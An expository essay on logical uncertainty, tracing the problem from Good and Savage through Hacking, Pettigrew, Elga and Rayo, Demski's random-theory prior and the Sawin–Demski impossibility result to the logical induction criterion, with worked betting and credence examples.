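# Logical uncertainty and how an objective can direct what a bounded reasoner works out

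## What logical uncertainty is and why standard probability theory excludes it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what a reasoner already knows. For example, someone may have read and understood every line of a computer program and still not know what it will print, because nobody has run it. In an abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein observe that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group working on the theory of reliable AI.) However, standard probability theory excludes logical uncertainty.

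*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire to distinguish logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty. An observer knows which algorithm the computer runs but not its output. The uncertainty is ordinary if the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see. It is logical if the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even and the observer has not had time to work out the answer.

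How the coin landed is an empirical fact. No amount of thinking in isolation will reveal it; somebody has to look. The parity of the digit is a logical fact: the axioms of arithmetic settle it, or one run of a known computation does, without any observation. Here thinking alone can and should change the observer's mind. (Looking may still be the quicker way to learn a logical fact, since tables of pi exist. It is never the only way.)

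Real problems usually mix the two. An engineer may not know how hard the wind will blow on a bridge, and may also not have solved the equations for how a given wind would affect it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an extreme case in which an agent is certain of the exact physics and starting conditions of its universe but doesn't know most of what they imply.

### Credences, utilities and coherence

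A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainty that a statement is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with credence 0.5 that a coin landed heads values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents. A utility function ranks outcomes numerically, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence that each will occur. If utility is money, buying the heads ticket for 30 cents has an expected utility of 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 30, or 20 cents. Standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good (1950) states the idea informally at the start of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, where he says that a rational decision depends on the values of the possible consequences and on degrees of belief that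 each will occur.

The theory also requires an agent's credences to be coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms: no credence is below 0, every logical truth gets credence 1, and when two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the credences in each. It follows that if A implies B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. For example, nobody should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

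In arithmetic the same rule has an absurd result. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ happens to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues then need three lines:

1. Because φ is a truth of arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ.
2. Whenever A implies B, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
3. So Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ), and a coherent reasoner is at least as sure of φ as that 1 + 1 = 2.

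If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the credence in φ has to be 0. A coherent reasoner therefore cannot give φ a probability of about one in ten, as any sensible person would. The argument also applies to every other digit, every theorem and the output of any program that eventually stops. Probability theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to Good.

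Omniscience is an idealisation, and mathematical results limit how closely real reasoners can approach it, however hard they try. D'Agostino (2013), in *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents*, collects the relevant results. Most researchers believe that no fast general method exists for checking whether a conclusion follows, even in propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". Once the logic includes "all" and "some", no general method exists at all. Demski and Garrabrant use Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to show that no program can compute credences that are fully coherent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so any machine that reasons about arithmetic will violate the probability axioms somewhere.

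The problem also arises in empirical science. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating credences on evidence, requires the probability of the observation under each hypothesis. A scientist who has not derived what a hypothesis predicts does not have this number. Astronomers knew about the slow drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, yet the discovery that general relativity accounts for it still counted as strong evidence for the theory. A coherent reasoner could have learned nothing from that discovery, because it would already have known everything the theory implied. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

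### Why a theorem is worth nothing to a coherent reasoner

The assumption of omniscience rests on an older doctrine that deduction gives no new information. D'Agostino traces this doctrine from the logical empiricists of the 1920s and 1930s to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who gave it a mathematical form in 1953. They identified the information in a sentence with the possible states of the world that the sentence excludes. "It will rain tomorrow" excludes every state in which tomorrow is dry, while "It will rain or it will not" excludes none and so has no content. A theorem also excludes none, however long its proof, because it is true in every possible state. On this measure, a month of calculation that ends in a digit of pi produces no information. D'Agostino asks how logic can be both trivial in this sense and computationally hard, and answers that it is trivial only for ideal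 agents.

The doctrine has consequences for action, as a case in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) illustrates. Moriarty has given Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has carelessly left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously, Watson may glance at it. But if his credences are coherent, he is already certain of the solution, because it is a logical truth. Glancing at the note would take a little effort and gain him nothing, so under the rule of maximising expected utility he should not look.

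One might just drop the requirement of coherence and let Watson hold whatever credences he has. Then the note is worth reading. Unfortunately everything else becomes permissible too, including more confidence in "sunny and windy" than in "sunny". What seems right is a halfway rule, under which credences must respect the obvious implications and may miss the others. Elga and Rayo show that no such rule exists for a single set of credences. Take a chain of statements A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously implies the next. Credences that respect every link satisfy

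q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). Many proofs consist of just such a chain, with obvious steps and a conclusion that is anything but obvious. Whoever respects all the steps at once has already respected the theorem.

The argument applies only to the credences a reasoner holds at one moment, so it does not rule out standards for how credences should improve as the reasoner thinks. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that alternative but choose a different solution, in which one mind holds several sets of credences for use in different circumstances.

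### The bookie who knows one more theorem

Any account of logical uncertainty has to explain where the famous Dutch book argument for coherence goes wrong. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this argument to support the probability axioms. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the reasoner's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. The tickets cost her $1.20 in total and exactly one of them will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book can be made against someone exactly when their credences are incoherent, and the argument's conclusion is that a rational agent is coherent.

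Now suppose the bet is on the digit of pi instead of the weather. A reasoner who has not computed the 87,653rd digit gives φ a credence of 0.1, and will buy or sell a $1 ticket on φ for 10 cents. The bookie has computed the digit. If it is not a 7, he sells her the ticket and keeps her 10 cents. If it is a 7, he buys the ticket from her and collects a dollar. Either bet is a Dutch book by de Finetti's definition, because she comes out ahead in no logically possible state of the world. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out in 1990 that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Demski and Garrabrant describe logic as a tree that grows from its axioms, and anyone who has explored a branch that the reasoner has not reached can offer her bets that she will accept and is certain to lose.

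A bookie who has secretly seen a coin land can also beat everyone who bets on it, but nobody calls those bettors irrational. They lose because they don't know the result, and this isn't a Dutch book because the same tickets would have won if the coin had landed the other way. The digit could not have been different, so the definition of a Dutch book doesn't distinguish an ignorant bettor from an incoherent one. That looks like a defect in the argument's list of possibilities more than a defect in the bettor. If the bookie hadn't computed the digits either, the bettor's 10-cent prices on a long run of remote digits would have served her well.

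Hacking, in 1967, and later Eells wanted to keep a weaker form of the Dutch book argument, with a standard that a limited reasoner could meet. Logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, does this by counting only betting strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.

Another worry is that credences between 0 and 1 in logical facts lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a bettor gives credence 0.5 to each parity of some remote digit. One parity is mathematically impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. The bet therefore seems to be worth at least half a billion. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, a forum post, replies by applying the same argument to a coin that has already landed. One face is contrary to fact, and if that were enough to make anything follow, a bet on the coin would also be worth half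 a billion, which nobody believes. The parallel is not exact, because arithmetic alone refutes the wrong parity, while refuting the wrong face requires looking at the coin. But it shows that the mistake is to credit the bettor with every valid implication, proved or not, which assumes logical omniscience again. She could use the implication "if the digit is odd, I win a billion" only if she had already proved that the digit is not odd.

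### Savage's digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory of personal probability, gave the problem its best-known form in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). In his example, a person has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, he would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize, because the theory's postulates imply that he should act on the logical consequences of everything he knows. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. He was "inclined to believe" it would end in paradox "but unable to demonstrate" it. Hacking replied that the difficulty was entirely general and not specific to pi.

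Standard probability theory assumes that a person knows every consequence of what he knows. Savage's bettor seems to have to compute everything because a limited person can meet that standard only by working out all those consequences. Watson seems to have no reason to look anything up because someone who already meets the standard has nothing left to work out. Neither case leaves room for choosing what to compute and what to leave alone, a choice that limited reasoners face constantly.

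Whether the bettor should pay for the computation depends on the prize and the price of computer time. Suppose he wins $1 for naming the digit correctly. A blind guess succeeds one time in ten, so it is worth 10 cents. Knowing the digit is worth the full dollar, so the computation is worth at most 90 cents, and if it costs $5 he should guess. If the prize is $1,000, the computation is worth $900 and he should pay for it. The digit and his credences are the same in both cases. One candidate for the paradox that Savage suspected is a regress, since working out whether a computation is worthwhile takes thought, which also uses resources.

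So the bettor has two things to settle, the first of which is what credence to hold in a fact he has not computed. For a far-off digit, one in ten looks right, but most cases offer no such easy count. When the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Bayes' theorem, as it stands, does not determine how much they should have raised it.

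The other question is which facts to work out at all, and the answer depends on what the reasoner wants. Two people with the same credences about pi may still have good reason to compute different digits, because they have bet on different digits. A third person, who has made no bet and is not curious, should compute none. Garrabrant and colleagues find in Savage's article an early form of the requirement that a reasoner work on the claims that matter to its decision, and only until the right choice is clear. They say that their own algorithm does not meet this requirement.

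Choosing what to compute still requires credences. If Savage's bettor were already 99% sure that the digit was a 7, the computation for the $1 prize would be worth at most a cent, and if he were certain, it would be worth nothing. A utility function can rank computations only for a reasoner whose credences about their results fall short of certainty, and coherence forbids such credences.

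## Ways to assign probabilities to statements not yet proved

A reasoner who is less than certain of logical facts cannot meet every requirement of coherence. Philosophers have mostly weakened the requirements, so that only the implications a person has noticed constrain her. Logicians and computer scientists have more often kept full coherence as the ideal that reasoning should approach, and looked for a program that does so.

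### Worlds the reasoner has not ruled out

The Dutch book argument is that it is irrational to accept bets that together lose money in every possible world, so its application depends on which worlds count as possible. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed counting every world that the person has not yet ruled out, including logically impossible ones. He called these worlds personally possible. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof may not have ruled out a world with the usual axioms of arithmetic and only finitely many primes. The bettor on the 87,653rd digit of pi has not ruled out worlds where it is a 7 or worlds where it isn't. Her ten-cent ticket wins in some of these worlds, so the bookie who sells it to her has not made a Dutch book.

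Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, extends Hacking's idea to cover learning. A person can remove a world from her list by looking, by deducing or by any other mental process, and the effect on her credences is the same in each case. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". Someone who has not looked at the form of C must allow for all eight combinations of true and false. At this stage no credences at all expose her to a Dutch book, not even a lower credence in C than in A. When she notices what C says, four combinations disappear and four remain:

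| A | B | A or B | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2/12 | 0 |
| true | false | true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| false | true | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| false | false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Her credence in a sentence is the total weight of the rows in which it is true. The weights in the "before" column give her credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". She then works out that A and B cannot both be true, so she removes the top row and divides the other weights by 10/12 to make them add up to 1 again. Her credences become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10, although she has observed nothing. This is ordinary Bayesian updating applied to rows of the table. Pettigrew shows that anyone who plans to update in a different way is open to a Dutch book, with some bets placed before the update and some after.

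Sometimes the table needs an extra column for whether one statement entails another. For Mercury's orbit, let H be general relativity and E the drift that astronomers already knew about. If the table contains only H and E, deducing E from H removes the row where H is true and E is false. But that row already had weight zero because E was certain, so the credence in H does not change. Pettigrew follows the philosopher Daniel Garber in giving "H entails E" its own column. Suppose a physicist puts weight 0.2 on H being true and entailing E, 0.1 on H being true and not entailing it, 0.2 on H being false and entailing E, and 0.5 on H being false and not entailing it. Her credence in H is 0.3. Once she derives E from H, only the two rows with weight 0.2 remain and her credence in H rises to 0.5, which shows how old evidence can support a new theory.

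A critic might object that the theory still requires a form of omniscience. A person must be certain of any sentence that holds in all the worlds she has not ruled out, and she might not notice that a sentence does. Pettigrew replies that the person's own reasoning ruled out the other worlds, and that she could not have done this without realising it. That reply seems too quick, because a long chain of obvious steps causes trouble here too. Suppose she checks each step on a different day. After the last check, no remaining world makes the premise true and the conclusion false, so the theory requires her to respect the whole implication, even if she has never put the steps together.

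The larger gap is that, before she has reasoned about the digit of pi, she can assign a credence of 0.1 or 0.9 to its being a 7 without breaking any rule. Garrabrant and colleagues group Hacking's proposal with one the computer scientist Paul Christiano made in 2014. Both require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then, when the reasoner may suspect a connection but cannot prove it.

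### Coherence over a few sentences at a time

Another way to weaken coherence is to require it only among the sentences a person is working with. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman, who had given the first formal account of coherence over sentences in 1964, described how the views of a reasoner with limited resources could be coherent within a restricted set of sentences. The rule that a person should not be more confident in "sunny and windy" than in "sunny" then applies only when the set contains both sentences.

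Elga and Rayo took their requirement of local coherence from Gaifman and built it into a theory of a divided mind. They represent a person by a table in which each row pairs a type of situation with a coherent set of credences, and the person acts on the row that matches her situation. Their example is two people working on a crossword, with four blanks followed by M and T. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it is a word ending in MT, but only one of them fills in the blanks. The other has the information for answering the question but not for solving the puzzle.

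The same device handles logic. In each row, the credences must respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" as they apply to the sentences the person is attending to. If she is attending to "it is windy and rainy" as a single unit, and not to "it is rainy", that row need not respect the inference from the first to the second. She can therefore be competent without being omniscient, because the obvious implications are spread across the table and no row contains them all. Elga and Rayo describe Gottlob Frege this way. He understood the logical system he had invented, but did not see that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him in 1902.

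When the person's attention moves, the rows update on whatever has become obvious. Suppose someone offers Watson, for £5, a ticket that pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

At first sight the sentence might be true, and any credence above 5% makes the ticket look worth buying. But Watson can think before he decides. He sees that the first bracket is true exactly when S is, and later that the last bracket is true exactly when W is. The part between them means that S and W are not both true. The sentence is therefore a contradiction, so his credence in it falls to zero and he doesn't spend £5 on the ticket.

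Local coherence can still be too demanding, as the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo. Suppose a card player is thinking about whether the next card is an ace or a heart, and gives credence 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. To be locally coherent, she must give exactly 16/52 to "ace or heart", although few people would call her irrational for not having done the sum. Elga and Rayo accept the point. They doubt that any concise mathematical definition of "obvious" would fit human beings, and they offer theirs as a toy model. The model also has the same gap as Hacking's theory, since it doesn't specify how likely Watson should have thought the sentence was before he analysed it.

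### Theories built at random

Several researchers have sought starting credences by treating full coherence as a target to approach. A distribution that is coherent over all the sentences of arithmetic can be uncertain only about statements that the axioms leave open, so it cannot be uncertain about a digit of pi. But a program might output credences and revise them forever, approaching such a distribution in the limit. Its credences along the way need not be coherent, so they can assign a probability of one in ten to a particular value of the digit. A distribution that some program approaches in this way is called computably approximable.

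Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a target of this kind. The mathematician Jeremy Hahn, who compared it with a rival by Marcus Hutter and found it the closer of the two to satisfactory, sets out the procedure:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, so that each extra symbol halves its chance.
2. Draw again, but never a sentence that contradicts the ones already drawn or follows from them.
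3. Continue forever, or until no sentences are left to draw.

The result is a random consistent theory. The probability of a sentence is the chance that a theory built this way makes it true.

A small example shows how the rule works. Let Q be some property of numbers, and let the only sentences be "1 has Q", "every number has Q" and their negations. If the lengths are 2 symbols for "1 has Q", 3 for its negation, 3 for the general claim and 4 for its negation, then the chances of being drawn first are 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Drawing the general claim first makes "1 has Q" true. If "1 has Q" is drawn first, the general claim is then twice as likely as its negation to be drawn next. Adding up the cases gives "1 has Q" a probability of 20/27, or about 0.74, and the general claim 14/27, or about 0.52. The general claim is less probable, as coherence requires. Once the reasoner proves that 1 has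 Q, the probability that every number does rises from 0.52 to 0.7, so the rule provides some ability to generalise as well as a starting credence.

Demski had considered a more obvious approach, which was to encode the sentences accepted so far as bits and update a universal prior on them. Researchers already had this prior for predicting strings of bits, and it gives weight to every program that might have produced them. But *Logical Prior Probability* explains that nothing in the prior marks the bits as sentences, so their logical consequences don't affect the probabilities. Even the negation of a sentence that the reasoner had already accepted would keep some probability.

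The random theory generalises badly from frequencies. The forum discussion *Results from MIRI's December workshop* gives an example in which a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. Someone picks a number in that range by an arbitrary calculation and asks whether it has Q. The sensible probability is 0.9, but Demski's rule gives about 0.5. A comment in the discussion explains that the early proposals handled what a reasoner can infer by proof, whereas this inference rests on a pattern. The failure is serious because Savage's bettor relies on the same kind of inference when she gives one in ten to a remote digit of pi. Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a third researcher later modified the rule to draw random programs instead of random sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes this version and a computable approximation to it.

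Someone who chooses which proofs a reasoner updates on can also manipulate its credences. Suppose a reasoner gives credence 1/2 to φ and to an unrelated statement B. A teacher proves that φ implies B. This rules out the case where φ is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4, so the credence in φ drops to 1/3. Two more theorems of the same form, each about a new unrelated statement, lower it to 1/5 and then 1/9. All the theorems are correct, and φ may be true. With enough such theorems, the teacher could push the credence as low as he liked, or raise it again by proving that the negation of φ implies other statements. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that prevents this, also based on random draws of sentences. Until the reasoner proves or refutes φ, φ could be the next sentence drawn, so its credence cannot fall below the chance of that draw. Similarly, its credence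 cannot rise above one minus the chance of drawing its negation.

### Generalising from instances without becoming dogmatic

Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for an enormous range of numbers. It seems reasonable to count this as evidence for the conjecture. Gaifman inductivity, a strong form of this idea, requires a reasoner's credence in a general claim to approach 1 as the instances she has confirmed approach all the instances.

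Under non-dogmatism, a reasoner's credence in a statement must not stay at 0 or 1 while nobody has proved or refuted the statement. The main reason is that, under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a credence of zero.

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted probabilities that satisfy both non-dogmatism and Gaifman's condition, are fully coherent, and allow learning from evidence. They found that the strictest form of non-dogmatism, which gives every logically consistent sentence a probability above zero, conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, in a language that names only one object, a, the only instance of "everything is red" is "a is red". Gaifman's condition therefore gives the two sentences the same probability, so "a is red but something is not" gets zero. But that sentence is consistent, since an unnamed object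 might not be red. Hutter and colleagues adopted a weaker form of non-dogmatism that is compatible with Gaifman's condition, proved that distributions with all the properties they wanted exist, and constructed one.

However, no program can approximate a distribution of this kind. Will Sawin and Demski proved this at a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report the following year. A Π₁ statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is a claim that every number passes some test that a computer can carry out. A Π₂ statement is a claim that for every number x there is a number y such that the pair passes such a test. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two. Sawin and Demski showed that if a computable sequence of credences converges to certainty in every true Π₁ statement, and has some plausible coherence properties,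 then it converges to arbitrarily low credences in some short, true Π₂ statements. In Garrabrant and colleagues' formulation, no belief state that is Gaifman inductive, non-dogmatic and even weakly coherent has a computable approximation.

A short argument shows where the conflict comes from.

1. Take any false Π₂ statement. Because it is false, there is some particular x for which no y works. "No y works for this x" is a true Π₁ statement, so by Gaifman inductivity its credence goes to 1. It contradicts the Π₂ statement, whose credence must therefore go to 0.
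2. Suppose also that no true statement ends at 0, which is the part of non-dogmatism that matters here. Then a Π₂ statement is true exactly when its limiting credence is above 0.
3. A program computes the credences. So "the limiting credence is above 0" amounts to saying that there are a positive fraction and a stage such that, at every later stage, the computed credence is at least that fraction.
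4. This would turn every "for every x there is a y" statement into a "there is an x such that for every y" statement with the same truth value. A standard theorem of logic says that no mechanical translation can do that. So at least one true Π₂ statement must end at 0.

Researchers therefore have to choose which property to give up. Hutter and colleagues in effect gave up computability, so their distribution can describe ideal reasoning, but no machine could approximate it. Demski's random theory keeps computable approximation and non-dogmatism, so it cannot be Gaifman inductive. If the axioms prove every instance of a general claim but not the claim itself, the claim's negation is consistent with the axioms and the procedure may still draw it. The credence in the claim therefore stays below 1 however many instances the reasoner checks. Garrabrant and colleagues also give up Gaifman inductivity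 in logical induction. The remaining option is to accept dogmatism, but then the reasoner ends up certain that some truth is false, and no evidence can correct the error.

Of these properties, Gaifman inductivity seems the least harmful to give up. Without it, someone who could check cases of Goldbach's conjecture forever, and found that each one held, might settle on a probability of 0.98 instead of 1. No actual reasoner can check every case, so losing this property makes little difference in practice.

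These conditions all concern the limit, but Savage's bettor has to decide now. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs a single number when given the input 7. A reasoner could be 100% sure that the output is 0, and also 100% sure that it is 1, until she runs the program. She can still be coherent in the limit if she then corrects herself.

### Which sentence to examine next

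The rules of Demski and of Hutter and colleagues also give no guidance on what to think about. Demski's procedure draws sentences by length, regardless of what anyone needs to know, and the distribution of Hutter and colleagues covers all sentences at once. Christiano proposed relaxing a constraint until somebody proves an implication, but this does not by itself determine which implication to try to prove.

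Hacking, Pettigrew, and Elga and Rayo go further by borrowing from decision theory. Pettigrew holds that a person should reason through a logical question when the expected improvement to her later decision outweighs the effort. He takes this from a theorem of Good's about the value of evidence, which Hacking had already applied to logical reasoning in 1967. This view lets him criticise someone who is too lazy to work out a simple implication. Elga and Rayo treat attending to a sentence as an action, which is rational if it has the highest expected utility. Midway through the bet, Watson could examine a new part of the sentence, go back over an old part or dwell on a childhood memory. If he cares about the money and thinks only the new part is likely to teach him something, he should examine it.

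But none of them specifies where Watson should get his estimate of how likely each line of thought is to teach him something. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this again threatens a regress, and suggest that at some point a person just has to choose an option without weighing whether to deliberate further.

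## Logical induction and what it leaves undecided

Hacking's theory and its successors leave open what a reasoner's credences should be before she has proved anything relevant. Demski and Hutter each started from an explicit distribution over sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from the whole sequence of a reasoner's credences. A sequence that meets this condition is called a logical inductor. A surprising amount follows from the condition, including that the reasoner gives a credence of about one in ten to each possible value of a digit of pi that is hard enough to compute. But the condition doesn't involve what the reasoner wants, so it doesn't help her choose what to work out.

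### A market in unproved statements

The setting is a market that stays open for an unlimited number of days. Every statement φ has a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner publishes her credences, Pₙ. As in the Dutch book argument, she must then buy or sell tickets on φ at the price Pₙ(φ).

A fixed procedure called a deductive process supplies proofs from outside the market. By day n, it has released a finite set of statements Dₙ, and it never retracts any of them. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest picturing the process as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner tries to assign high credences to statements long before the process releases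 them.

The bookies are computer programs, called traders. On day n, a trader reads the price history and produces an order. In one example from the paper, a trader buys four tickets on "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three on "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one on Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. The four tickets will pay $4, and the trader will owe $1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The trader therefore gains 53 cents if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

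Traders face two restrictions. They must be efficient, which means the time a trader takes to produce its order for day n can grow like n² or n¹⁰, but not like 2ⁿ (this is called polynomial time). They must also be continuous, so a tiny change in the prices can make only a tiny change in the order.

A trader's trades must vary continuously with prices because some sentences are about the market itself. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A ticket on χ pays $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at every other price would profit whatever price the reasoner chose. A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. If it buys at some prices and sells at others, it does neither at some price in between.

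### What it takes to exploit the market

Many tickets will not pay out for a very long time, so the definition must include a way to value them in the meantime. A world here is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every statement. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Like Hacking's personally possible worlds, plausible worlds may be logically impossible. A world where the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 3 and a 7 stays plausible until the deductive process releases something that excludes it.

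Each plausible world gives a value to a trader's cash and tickets. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, have a floor but no ceiling. In symbols, if Tᵢ is the trade on day i, the numbers

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every n and every W plausible on day n,

never fall below some fixed amount but rise above every amount.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process releases it on day 10. A trader buys one ticket a day.

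| End of day | Tickets held | Total paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | +$500 | +$500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and from day 10 it gains 50 cents a day forever. To stop this, the reasoner has to raise her price towards $1 fast enough to keep the trader's total gains bounded. If the price on day n is 1 − 1/n, the trader's daily gains from day 10 are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on of a dollar, and their total eventually exceeds any fixed sum. If the price is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, the gains from day 10 on total less than a cent.

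A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", at least ten of the tickets pay $1 each in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices don't change, it can repeat the purchase without limit.

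Under the logical induction criterion, a computable sequence of credences P₁, P₂, … is a logical inductor over a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D.

A bookie who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can beat her on the 87,653rd digit, and on a thousand other digits he has worked out in advance, without showing that she is irrational. Under the logical induction criterion, his winnings count against her only if he has an efficient method that keeps winning, at limited risk, for as long as the market is open.

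### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this criterion can be met. They show how to construct a computable logical inductor for every deductive process.

The construction starts with setting prices against a single trader. Suppose that, at price p, a trader orders 10 × (0.7 − p) tickets on φ. At 50 cents it buys two tickets, at 90 cents it sells two, and at 70 cents it does nothing. The algorithm runs the trader's program before it publishes any prices, so it can choose 70 cents and leave the trader with no gain. If the trader would buy at every price, the algorithm chooses $1, because a ticket bought for $1 cannot make a profit. With many statements, the order for each may depend on the prices of all the others. A suitable list of prices still exists because any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves some point where it was (Brouwer's fixed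 point theorem). The theorem doesn't provide the list, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the trader could gain at most a tiny amount.

The remaining step is to turn all the traders into one. In simplified form:

1. List every efficiently computable trader, and cut back each one's orders so that it can never lose more than $1.
2. Start a pool with the first trader, and add the next one on the list each day. Count the first trader's orders at half their size, the second's at a quarter, the third's at an eighth, and so on.
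3. On day n, set prices at which the pool can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars.

Over all the days, the pool gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. If the third trader exploited the market, the pool would receive an eighth of that trader's gains, and the other traders could cost the pool at most seven-eighths of a dollar. An eighth of an unlimited sum is still unlimited, so the pool would gain more than $1, which the prices rule out. The same argument works for every trader on the list.

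The resulting credences combine the knowledge built into many narrowly specialized traders. One trader might only check that the prices of a statement and its negation add up to a dollar, while another might trade only on statements about the outputs of one program.

### What follows from the criterion

The proofs of the main theorems follow the same pattern. If the credences lacked the property being proved, one could describe a trader that profits from its absence, but no such trader exists.

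The simplest result is that the credences Pₙ(φ) converge to a limit, P∞(φ), for every statement φ. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. The limiting credences are also coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms.

Non-dogmatism follows too. Suppose the price of a statement fell towards zero even though the axioms never refute it. A trader could buy one ticket when the price drops to 50 cents, another when it drops to 25 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total but collect an unlimited number of tickets, and there would always be a plausible world in which they all pay out. So the price must converge to a value above zero.

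Demski's approach already gave computable credences that are coherent in the limit. Where logical induction goes further is in its timing. Provability induction is the theorem that, if φ₁, φ₂, … are all theorems and an efficient program can write out the list, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

The program only has to write the statements down, not prove them, and the proofs may be enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. For any particular input n, running the program proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but the run may last far beyond day n. Even so, once n is large enough, the inductor's credence in the statement about input n is close to 1 by day n. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims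 to have reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

Credences come to match the logical relations between statements in the same way. In the example, the credences that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 add up to nearly 1 by day n, even if nobody can yet tell which output is right. If exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, the seven credences add up to nearly 3. The reasoner therefore can't keep being certain of two incompatible outputs, as coherence in the limit allows, though the criterion still permits any particular lapse.

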